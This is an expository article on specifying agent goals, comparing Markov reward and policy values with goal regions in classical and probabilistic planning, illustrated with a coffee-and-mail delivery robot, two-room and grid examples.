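# Goals as policy values and goals as target sets of states: how each is specified, combined and planned with

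## States, policies and two ways to write down a goal

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is any system that repeatedly takes in its situation and responds with an action, such as a robot, a chess program or a thermostat. A goal is the part of the agent's specification that separates good behaviour from bad, and there are two standard ways to write one down. The first assigns a number to each complete way of behaving, with higher numbers for better behaviour. The second specifies a set of situations that count as success, and the agent has to reach one of them. A courier working on commission has the first kind of goal, while a courier with a single parcel to deliver to a single address has the second.

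The numerical form comes from utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms ranks them by the average of some number attached to the outcomes. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that improve by trial and error, also uses averages, but of rewards instead of utilities. The set form comes from classical planning, the branch of AI that produced STRIPS, the planner for the early robot Shakey.

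### A robot, some coffee and a wet floor

Both forms rest on the same model of the world. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) and *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) both use the example of an office robot that carries coffee and mail. Here, a similar robot works in a building with five places arranged in a ring, in this order: coffee room, mail room, hallway, office and lab. Somebody has just mopped the hallway. The robot starts in the coffee room. Sam, in the office, wants coffee, and a bundle of Sam's mail is in the mail room. With each action, the robot can move one place in either direction, pick up one item, or hand one item over.

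A state describes everything the model represents about the situation at one moment. The example here uses five features: where the robot is, whether it has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot has the mail. The robot can be in five places and the other four features are yes-or-no, so there are 5 × 2⁴ = 80 states. (Poole and Mackworth's robot has four places, which gives 64.) One more state, in which the robot has fallen over, brings the total to 81. The lab also contains a vase, which none of the features record.

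The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For this robot, every action works with certainty except a move into the hallway, which leaves it upright there with probability 0.95 and on its back with probability 0.05. It can't get up after a fall, so the fallen state is a dead end from which no delivery is possible. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A model with states, actions and transition probabilities of this sort, usually with a reward as well, is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov property is a property of the model, not of the world. If the past matters, a modeller can often include the relevant part of it in the state, which makes the state space larger.

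A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or more generally after each history. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that actually occur. Four policies will do for comparison:

- **Hallway.** The robot picks up coffee, then mail, and cuts through the wet hallway to the office. Seven actions, if it stays upright.
- **Dry route.** It makes the same pickups but goes back past the coffee room and through the lab. Eight actions.
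- **Two trips.** It takes the coffee straight to Sam through the lab, then returns for the mail by the same dry way. Twelve actions.
- **Coffee only.** It delivers the coffee with its fourth action and stops.

### The task as a policy value

To write the task in numbers, a designer chooses a reward for each step. Say 10 for bringing Sam the coffee, 5 for the mail, −1 for moving into the wet hallway and 0 for everything else. This is a Markov reward, since it depends only on the current state and action. The policy value is then

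V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t (counting from 0), and E is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9 the dry route earns 10 × 0.9⁶ for the coffee and 5 × 0.9⁷ for the mail, 7.71 in all. The hallway policy delivers both items one step sooner but succeeds only 95% of the time, which gives 8.13, and the wet floor then takes off 0.73, for a total of 7.40.

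The same calculation can start from any state, and the result, V^π(s), is the value function of the policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, a recurrence in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Most algorithms for MDPs apply this recurrence systematically, working backward from later states to earlier ones. In the two-trips policy, the robot in the office after the coffee handover needs eight more actions to deliver the mail, so that state is worth 5 × 0.9⁷ = 2.39. One step earlier, when the robot still has the coffee, the value is 10 + 0.9 × 2.39 = 12.15. The start is three steps before that and is worth 0.9³ × 12.15 = 8.86.

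An expected value also weighs the size of a reward against the probability of getting it. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, coffee handovers succeed three times in ten, mail handovers always succeed, and the robot earns 3 at every step with no coffee request outstanding and 1 at every step with no mail waiting. A robot holding both items with one action left should hand over the mail, for an expected 1.0 against 0.9 for the coffee. A robot holding neither, with three actions left, should go for coffee, because fetching it leaves two attempts at the handover, for an expected 2.43 against 2.0 for the mail.

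Discounting keeps an agent's total reward finite. Without it, an agent that runs forever can accumulate infinite reward under many different policies, and the totals no longer rank them. The discount factor can also represent the probability that the agent keeps running, so a designer should use γ = 0.9 for a robot with a 10% chance of breaking down at each step. The case for discounting is weaker for machines that are unlikely to break down soon, and Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) call it a mathematical hack in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. Their counterexample is a line of positions from 0 to 5, with the goal at 5 and a cost of x + 1 for each step taken from position x. Walking from 0 to the goal has a total cost of 15, while staying at 0 adds a cost of 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.5, walking has a cost of 3.56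 and staying has a cost of 2, so the policy that minimizes discounted cost never leaves 0.

### The task as a goal region

The set form doesn't require putting numerical values on outcomes. The goal region G contains every state in which Sam no longer wants coffee, no mail is waiting and the robot is carrying no mail. The robot's location and whether it is holding a coffee can vary, so G has 10 of the 81 states. The natural measure of a policy is its reach probability, P(π enters G), the chance that its trajectory is in G at some step. If everything in the model were certain, as classical planning originally assumed, this probability would be 0 or 1.

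G does not account for the wet floor. One remedy is a reach-avoid goal, which requires entering G without first entering the hallway. Here are the four policies under all three measures.

| Policy | Actions to finish | Policy value | Reach probability | Reach-avoid probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 7 | 7.40 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Dry route | 8 | 7.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Two trips | 12 | 8.86 | 1 | 1 |
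| Coffee only | never | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |

Regions also appear in the reward framework. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option as a reusable skill with three parts: a policy, the set of states where it may start, and a rule for when it stops. One of their examples is a robot's skill of docking with its charger, which may start only when the charger is in sight and stops when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger. For the delivery robot, "bring coffee" could start whenever the robot is upright and Sam wants coffee, and stop when Sam has it or the robot has fallen. The two-trips policy is "bring coffee" followed by "bring mail". The states where each skill stops successfully form a small goal region.

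### Speed, partial success and the vase

The region G does not distinguish between eight actions and twelve, since both dry policies enter it with certainty. The policy value does distinguish between them, though perhaps not as the designer expected. Two trips has the highest value although it finishes last, because the coffee, the more valuable item, reaches Sam on the fourth action instead of the seventh. Discounting favors early reward, not necessarily early completion. A designer who wants the whole job done quickly would do better to give a negative reward for every action until both deliveries are complete.

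The gap is wider for partial success. Coffee only scores 7.29, slightly below the hallway policy, but by reach probability it scores 0, the same as a robot that never leaves the coffee room. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) gives everyday requests that a plain region cannot capture, such as fetching three books from the library, or just the other two if one is out. It also reports that 55 of 67 papers with planning algorithms at three conferences in the 1990s defined success as all-or-nothing.

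Graded credit requires somebody to choose the grades. The designer of the reward decided that coffee is worth twice as much as mail and that a step onto the wet floor carries a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the hallway policy would have scored 7.77 and beaten the dry route; the two policies tie at about 0.59. Nobody asked to keep a robot off a wet floor has such a figure in mind. The numbers also mean little on their own. Multiplying all the rewards by seven leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which is why Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation whose meaning is the preference among policies that it induces. The reach-avoid goal doesn't require a numerical trade-off between coffee and wet floors, but it also can't express that crossing the hallway would be fine in an emergency.

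Some tasks are never finished. Boutilier and colleagues consider a robot whose user keeps asking for coffee and whose mailroom keeps filling up. If the goal is the set of states with no outstanding requests, the robot meets it only until the next request arrives, and a plan that just has to reach that set need not leave the robot anywhere useful afterwards. If requests are frequent and delays are heavily penalized, the robot should wait in the coffee room. This preference is easy to express as a sum of rewards over time, but not as a single set of states to reach.

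The policies also differ in how much they endanger the vase if the robot is clumsy. The two-trips policy sends the robot through the lab three times, the dry route once, and the hallway policy not at all. Neither way of writing the goal captures this difference. Adding a feature for the vase to the state would not be enough, because the reward would still be 0 whether the vase was intact or broken, and G would contain both kinds of state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses a similar case, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and adds the harder problem that a designer cannot list in advance everything the robot might break.

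A goal region can be read more charitably, as a claim about preferences. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) take a goal to mean that, all else equal, an outcome where it holds is at least as good as one where it doesn't. Their example is a hungry monkey that wants bananas. It may get them quickly or slowly, and may slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without. Read this way, G implies that delivery with the vase intact is at least as good as no delivery with the vase intact, and leaves open whether delivery is worth a broken vase. That is surely closer to what Sam meant. But a robot needs more than this to act, and Wellman and Doyle accept that such goals do not settle every choice. A robot that just maximises its reach probability makes the remaining choices as if the vase were worth nothing.

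The disagreements in the table come from what the designer chose to write, and they do not show that one form can pick out behaviour the other cannot. The probability that a policy reaches the target set is itself a policy value, and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) defines the value of a policy as exactly that probability. It is more useful to compare the forms on three points: what each can express, given that no Markov reward produces some rankings of policies; how two goals in the same form combine into one; and what a planner can do with a goal besides rank finished policies, such as search backwards from a region to the robot's current state.

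## Goals as values over policies

The delivery robot has far more than four policies. With 81 states and six actions (two moves, two pickups and two handovers), there are 6⁸¹, or about 10⁶³, ways to choose one action for each state. A complete goal ranks all of these policies, which are too many for anyone to list. The designer wrote three rewards instead, and the formula for the policy value turned them into a ranking.

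Abel and Ho compare this arrangement to language. Linguists separate an expression's syntax (its form and the rules for building it) from its semantics (its meaning). On this view, rewards are like words, the policy value is like a sentence made from them, and the meaning is the ranking of policies. Two reward functions are synonyms if they give the same ranking of policies.

Besides rescaling all the rewards, a designer can produce a synonym by potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the γΦ from one step cancels the −Φ from the next, so the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount. Suppose Φ is 2 whenever the delivery robot holds coffee and 0 otherwise.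 With γ = 0.9, picking up the coffee adds 1.8 to the reward, each later step with the coffee in hand subtracts 0.2, and handing it over subtracts 2. On the dry route these add up to 0 after discounting. The shaping gives a learning robot an early hint that coffee matters without changing the ranking of policies.

The costs are essential, as Abel and Ho's example of a runner preparing for a marathon shows. The runner sets an extra goal of beating the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, the runner can keep collecting the bonus for this goal by alternating slower and faster days.

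### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal and what the reward may be based on.

If a goal is just one policy to follow, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. A reward of 1 for every action the policy would take, and 0 for every other action, makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy whose choice depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But they argue that this test is too weak, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect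 policies correctly.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice can think of her task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, such as the dry route and the two-trips policy, with everything else unacceptable;
- an ordering of policies, possibly partial, with some great, some merely good and some to avoid;
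- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can capture requests such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if each of them has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable policy. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the highest value. For the two kinds of ordering, the values or the discounted sums of reward must follow Alice's order. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward expresses.

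### Two rooms and a trailing cable

A small example proves this. A robot passes through two rooms, keeping to the left or the right in each. It trails a cable that snags if the robot changes sides, so Alice accepts the policies LL and RR but not LR or RL. The state records only which room the robot is in.

Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for going left and right in the first room, and b_L and b_R the rewards in the second. Then V(LL) = a_L + γb_L, V(LR) = a_L + γb_R, and so on. Adding up the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair gives the same total:

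V(LL) + V(RR) = a_L + a_R + γ(b_L + b_R) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of the four rewards works, whatever the discount factor. Whether going left in the second room is good depends on what happened in the first, but its reward is the same either way.

The equation also makes the strict version of the test harder to pass. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except RL. Setting a_L = b_R = 1 and the other two rewards to 0 gives RL a value of 0 and the other three policies positive values. The strict version requires those three to tie, and the equation then forces RL to tie with them.

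A goal region made of the original states fails here too, because all four policies visit the same rooms and leave by the same door. Both forms of goal work again if the state also records which side the cable is on. The second room then becomes two states. A reward of 1 for matching the cable gives LL and RR a value of γ and the other two policies a value of 0.

Abel and colleagues' version of the example accepts only policies that choose different actions in the two states, and the same algebra shows that no reward can express it. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, less troubling counterexample, Alice insists on a particular action in a state the robot can never reach. No reward can enforce this because the action doesn't affect the value from the start.

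Abel and Ho restate the theorem too strongly, as if such a task existed in every finite environment. But if the robot makes one choice and then stops, Alice can reward the acceptable choices and no others.

### Searching for a reward

Alice can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues to find a suitable reward for a given environment and task, or to establish that none exists. The algorithm calculates a policy's value in a second way, as a sum over all states and actions. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a state, multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later visits discounted. These expected counts don't depend on the rewards, so the requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm can then use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under such inequalities, to look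 for rewards that satisfy all of them with the largest possible margin.

Comparing the acceptable policies with all the others would take too long, so the algorithm compares them only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. For the delivery robot, a policy has at most 81 × 5 = 405 neighbours of any kind, out of 10⁶³ policies. Checking the neighbours is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, leads from any policy that isn't optimal to one that is. If the acceptable policies are worth more than all their unacceptable neighbours, no such series can lead from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one, so the optimal policies are acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore pass through one of the neighbours before it reaches an acceptable policy, and the starting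 policy is worth no more than that neighbour. In the two-room case, the neighbours of LL and RR are LR and RL, and the largest possible margin is 0, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as rewards can be any number. If Alice can use only a few fixed reward levels, such as 0 and 1, matching a policy ordering becomes NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

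Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how often no Markov reward can express a task. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a random transition function and a discount factor of 0.95, and a standard task had two acceptable policies. They varied six features of the environment or the task, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the sets grew larger and, most noticeably, as the acceptable policies became less alike. The two-room problem is therefore unlikely to be a rare exception. The results don't show how often real tasks fail, because real tasks aren't random sets of policies.

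In a second experiment, a learning agent had to cross a grid of four columns and three rows with a goal in one square and a fire in another. Each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, the agent quickly learned one of these policies when trained with a reward designed by the algorithm. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the designed reward already contained a lot of information about the right answer.

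### Five conditions on a goal

An algorithm can test one task at a time, but in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) looked for the general condition that separates goals with a Markov reward from goals without one. They define a goal as a preference among histories, and among gambles over histories, without reference to any particular environment. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. This definition already excludes Alice's demand about the unreachable state, because two policies that produce identical histories must count as equally good.

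Four of their five conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if an apple is better than a banana, then a coin toss between an apple and chocolate is better than the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

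These four give every history h a utility u(h). The reward for each new step can then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but the agent may need to remember the whole history to calculate this reward.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Take any two futures and put the same first step t in front of both. The strength of the designer's preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, but the factor has to be the same for every pair of futures, and the preference can't reverse. The utility of a history then breaks into two parts:

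u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) depends only on the step t. This is the same recurrence that makes the Bellman equation work. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions hold if and only if a Markov reward of this form exists, and they have formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4. Unlike the constant γ in the coffee example, their discount factor may vary from step to step.

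The two-room task breaks the fifth condition, under which a common first step can't reverse a preference. Alice wants the robot to go left in the second room if it went left in the first, and right if it went right. To satisfy both wishes under this condition, "left in the second room" would have to be both better and worse than "right in the second room".

The reward hypothesis is true only of goals that meet the five conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question one of these conditions, completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values such as happiness and justice, which may have no common measure. Declining to compare two such values is different from being indifferent between them, and a reward function cannot represent the difference.

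Independence fails for goals with a limit on risk. Suppose the designer wants the most delivery reward, not counting the wet-floor penalty, with at most a 4% chance of a fall. The hallway policy earns 8.13 but falls 5% of the time, so the designer prefers the dry route, which earns 7.71. If the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two, it falls 2.5% of the time and earns 7.92 on average, so the designer prefers the coin toss to always taking the dry route. This violates independence, under which replacing half of the dry route with the less preferred hallway policy can't be an improvement. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits also break continuity.

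The goal may not be at fault here, since an employer could reasonably set a maximum accident rate. But such a goal has the odd consequence that a robot may do best by choosing at random whether to take the dangerous route, simply to use up the risk it is allowed.

### Risk and lost options

Expected reward does not account for risk in the reward itself. In Skalse and Abate's example, a policy that always earns 5 ranks below one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, because the second has an expected reward of 5.5. Economists usually represent caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total reward. The safe policy then ranks higher, scoring √5 ≈ 2.24 against ½√11 ≈ 1.66 for the gamble.

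Adjusting the individual rewards does not achieve the same effect, because the value of a step now depends on what came before. Leaving discounting aside, a reward of 5 raises the square root of the total by 2.24 if the agent starts with nothing, but only by 1 if it already has 4. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their totals can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, which rules out a square root, logarithm or other curve. The exception is environments shaped like a tree, where each state has only one possible past and so determines the running total.

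A preference for low variance raises a different problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. If the agent subtracts a large enough multiple of the variance from its average reward, it should choose the opposite of whatever it received, so that the total is always 1. With even odds, this beats always taking the 1 if the multiple is greater than 2. An agent without memory can't do this unless the first reward is added to the state. But at a multiple of 3, the agent would also prefer a certain 0 to a coin toss between 0 and 1, although the coin toss can't leave it worse off. Independence looks like a reasonable requirement here, so it matters little that reward can't express the goal. The square root doesn't have this defect, because it satisfies the first four conditions and breaks only the fifth.

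Some instructions concern what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot need not return, but it must be able to. In the delivery robot's building, the only state with no way back is the fallen state, so a penalty for falling would capture the instruction. In another building, a one-way door might also cut the robot off, and a penalty for falling would not cover that. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but that no single Markov reward works in all environments unless the modal part makes no real difference. The designer must therefore know which states are traps before writing the reward, but finding them is often part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

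Abel and colleagues found the same dependence on the environment in tasks that aren't modal. Their example has two environments with the same states and actions, but the action that keeps the agent in place in one moves it in the other. Alice wants the agent to take a certain action in each of two states. Taking these actions keeps the agent in one state in the first environment and in the other state in the second. A reward attached to states can express the task in either environment, but the same reward can't express it in both.

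### Seventeen notations compared

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares the expressiveness of 17 notations for objectives, including Markov reward. One notation is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone.

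The result is a partial order, in which many notations are neither above nor below each other. This table describes seven of them.

| Notation | What it assigns to a policy | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Cannot express the two-room task |
| Reward machine | The same, with rewards that also depend on a finite memory | Value cannot jump after a tiny change of policy |
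| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Ignores differences confined to the early steps |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the trajectory satisfies a formula | Cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Function of trajectories | Expected score of the whole trajectory | Cannot express "at least this probability, and more is no better" |
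| Function of policies | Any number at all | Cannot express some strict priorities |
| Policy ordering | A place in a ranking | None, by definition |

The delivery robot shows some of these limits. Each of its four policies either finishes within twelve actions or stops short of finishing, so all four have a long-run average reward of 0. Now suppose the robot leaves the coffee room with probability p at each step. It never leaves if p is 0, but it eventually leaves with probability 1 if p is above 0, however small. Its probability of ever reaching the mail room can therefore jump from 0 to 1, while a discounted sum of Markov rewards changes only gradually with p. This means reach probability can rank policies in a way that no discounted Markov reward does.

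The policy ordering is the most expressive because it lists the ranking directly. Just below it are two groups, each able to express something the other can't. Functions of policies can distinguish policies that differ only in unreachable states. Rankings based on several expected rewards can't do that, but they can express lexicographic goals, in which one aim has strict priority over another. For example, a designer may want the lowest possible chance of a fall and consider speed only to break ties. If every chance of a fall is possible, and each allows a faster and a slower policy, a single number per policy can't represent this ranking. Each chance would need its own interval of numbers, from its slower policy to its faster one, and no two intervals could overlap. Every interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more possible chances than fractions.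 Such a goal also breaks Bowling and colleagues' continuity condition, because no gain in speed can compensate for even a tiny increase in the chance of a fall.

Subramani and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that none of the most expressive notations is practical to optimize in general. One highly expressive notation applies an arbitrary function to the values of several Markov rewards. To reach its full expressive power, it needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which for the delivery robot means 81 × 6 × 81 = 39,366 rewards. Among the less expressive notations, there is no obvious best choice, because reward machines, limit averages, temporal logic and two variations on Markov reward can each express a ranking that the other four cannot.

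### The case for Markov reward

The best argument for Markov reward is computational. Dynamic programming, the systematic use of the Bellman equation, can find the best of the delivery robot's 10⁶³ policies by keeping one value for each of 81 states and repeatedly checking six actions in each. This works because the value of the future depends only on the present state. Neither a list of rankings nor an arbitrary score for complete trajectories has this structure.

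Adding memory to the state can also repair many of the failures. In the two-room task, the agent needed to remember one side of a corridor. A cautious agent with a square-root utility needs to remember its total so far and, if later rewards are discounted, the number of steps it has taken. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer's state include a finite machine that tracks progress. Memory has to be selective, though, because the number of possible histories grows quickly. The two-trips policy is twelve actions long, and there are about 2.2 billion action sequences of that length. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on complete histories are practical for learning. Specifying goals that unfold over time is therefore largely a matter of finding a small memory that is sufficient.

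Memory doesn't help with every goal. A 4% limit on falls restricts how often they happen across many runs, which a record of a single run can't show. An instruction never to lose the way back depends on facts about the environment that the agent may not have learned yet. For such cases, Skalse and Abate point to specialized algorithms that handle constraints, strict priorities, risk and some modal tasks directly. They also prove that a single Markov reward can replace several only when the designer accepts a weighted sum of them.

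Work from 2025 extends the notation in several ways. Abel and Ho list the lexicographic goals of Shakerinava and colleagues as more expressive than Markov reward but unsuited to dynamic programming. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the probability of each total a policy might earn, instead of just the average. This can help an agent generalize, but it doesn't allow new goals on its own, since the agent still maximizes the average. Ávila Pires and colleagues combine this approach with a "stock", a running quantity stored in the state, and can then express goals such as keeping a total within a range.

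Davidson and colleagues write goals as programs that produce rewards. Davidson and Gureckis motivated this approach in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they consider plain reward maximization inadequate both for people who give goals to machines and for agents that invent their own. A program can keep count, wait for one event before rewarding another, and use the same component in several goals. Abel and Ho rate such programs as more expressive than Markov reward. For the two-room task, the program would be a single line that compares the two sides. To plan for it with the Bellman equation, someone still has to notice that the program stores the first side and add that side to the state.

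## Goals as sets of states to reach

Classical planning starts with a statement of what should be true when the job is done. A reward instead scores the steps of the job, and a separate formula turns those scores into a ranking.

A classical planner describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* defines a planning problem as the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end, and a set of actions with their costs. Each action has preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. For the delivery robot, "hand over coffee" requires the robot to be in the office and have coffee. The action adds "Sam has coffee" and deletes "the robot has coffee".

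The goal is a partial description of a state. If it consists of "Sam has coffee" and "Sam has the mail", every state that contains both facts satisfies the goal, whatever else is true in it. In a world with 20 facts, a goal of two facts leaves 18 unspecified, so up to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states satisfy it. These states form the goal region.

Classical planning also assumes that the agent sees everything, that only its actions change the world, and that each action has one possible outcome. A mail room that keeps filling up violates the second assumption, and the wet hallway violates the third.

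### Reaching, staying and avoiding

An achievement goal requires the agent to enter a set of states at least once. A maintenance goal requires it to stay in a set, and an avoidance goal requires it to stay out of one. Maintenance and avoidance are the same problem, since staying in a set means avoiding everything outside it.

Avoiding a set is different from reaching a state outside it, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. A robot in the coffee room has reached a state outside the wet hallway, but it may enter the hallway on its next move. The probability of avoiding a set forever is 1 minus the probability of ever reaching it, so the best policy for avoiding the set is the one least likely to reach it.

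### Working backwards

A goal written as facts allows a planner to start at the end. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) gives the rule for one step back: choose an action that brings about part of the goal, remove the facts it adds, and put in its preconditions. Going back through "hand over coffee" turns the goal above into "the robot is in the office, the robot has coffee, and Sam has the mail". This new description covers every state from which the handover would complete the job, and the planner never has to list those states. (The action must not delete any fact that the goal still needs.)

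Backward search ignores actions that contribute nothing to the goal. But it handles sets of states, and good estimates of the remaining distance are harder to design for sets, so planners more often search forward. In symbolic search, handling sets is an advantage. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) describes a method in which each backward step computes a preimage, the set of all states from which some action leads into the current set.

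A small grid shows the procedure in full. The robot has six cells, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 directly below them. Each action moves it to a neighbouring cell, and the goal region is cell 3. If every move works, the planner proceeds as follows:

- Start with {3}.
- Add cells 2 and 6, which are one move away.
- Add cells 1 and 5, each of which has a move into the set so far.
- Add cell 4.
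- Look for further cells, find none, and stop.

A cell that joins in round n is n moves from the goal. The planner also gets a complete policy, because each cell has a move to a cell that joined one round earlier.

Cell 2 now has ice on it and cell 5 has a puddle. Both are beside an open stairwell, and the robot can't climb back up if it falls. A move out of cell 2 succeeds with probability 0.6, leaves the robot where it is with probability 0.25, and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.15. A move out of cell 5 succeeds with probability 0.9 and sends the robot down the stairs with probability 0.1.

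The planner now has to choose between two kinds of preimage, which *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) calls strong and weak. The strong preimage of a set contains the states with an action that is certain to lead into the set, while the weak preimage contains those with an action that might. Repeatedly taking strong preimages adds only cell 6, because every move from cells 2 and 5 risks a fall, and cells 1 and 4 lead only to those two cells or to each other. Repeatedly taking weak preimages adds all six cells, just as on the dry floor. A robot in cell 1 therefore has a chance of success but no guarantee, and neither set gives the probability.

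### The probability of getting there

Let κ(x) be the highest reach probability that any policy achieves from state x. It equals 1 on the goal region, and everywhere else it satisfies

κ(x) = max_a Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The robot picks the action with the best average of κ over the places where it may end up. For cell 2 the best move is to the right, which gives κ(2) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × κ(2) + 0.15 × 0, and so κ(2) = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

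A planner can solve the equation for all cells at once by value iteration. It sets κ to 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side from the previous round's values.

| Cell | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 (ice) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 (goal) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
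| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 (puddle) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains, round k of value iteration gives the probability of reaching the goal within k steps. With two or three steps left, a robot in cell 1 has the best chance of reaching the goal if it crosses the ice. With four, it can take the safer route through cells 4, 5 and 6, which is twice as long.

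Probability 1 is weaker than a guarantee. Suppose the ice only held the robot in place, so that each move out of cell 2 worked with probability 0.6 and otherwise did nothing. Then κ(2) would be 1, since the robot could keep trying, but no fixed number of attempts would be sure to succeed, so the strong preimage would still leave out cell 2.

### Which solution is the right one

The equation has more than one solution. For the stairwell it reduces to κ equals itself, which every number satisfies, and setting κ to 1 everywhere solves the whole system. Fixing the stairwell at 0 removes this solution, but other false ones remain. Cells 1 and 4 can each take their value from the other, so any shared value between 0.9 and 1 satisfies the equation. If that value is 1, a robot that walks back and forth between the two cells forever would count as certain to arrive.

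The correct solution is the smallest one. Value iteration from 0 finds it because each round counts only runs that have reached the goal, so the values rise towards the true probability and never exceed it. An end component is a set of states in which the agent can remain forever, such as cells 1 and 4 together. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) restates the known result that there is only one solution if the only end components are the goal and the failure state, whose values the planner fixes.

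With the stairwell's value set to 0, the largest solution instead gives the highest probability of never falling down the stairs. This probability is 1 for cells 1 and 4, because a robot that only has to avoid the stairwell can walk back and forth forever.

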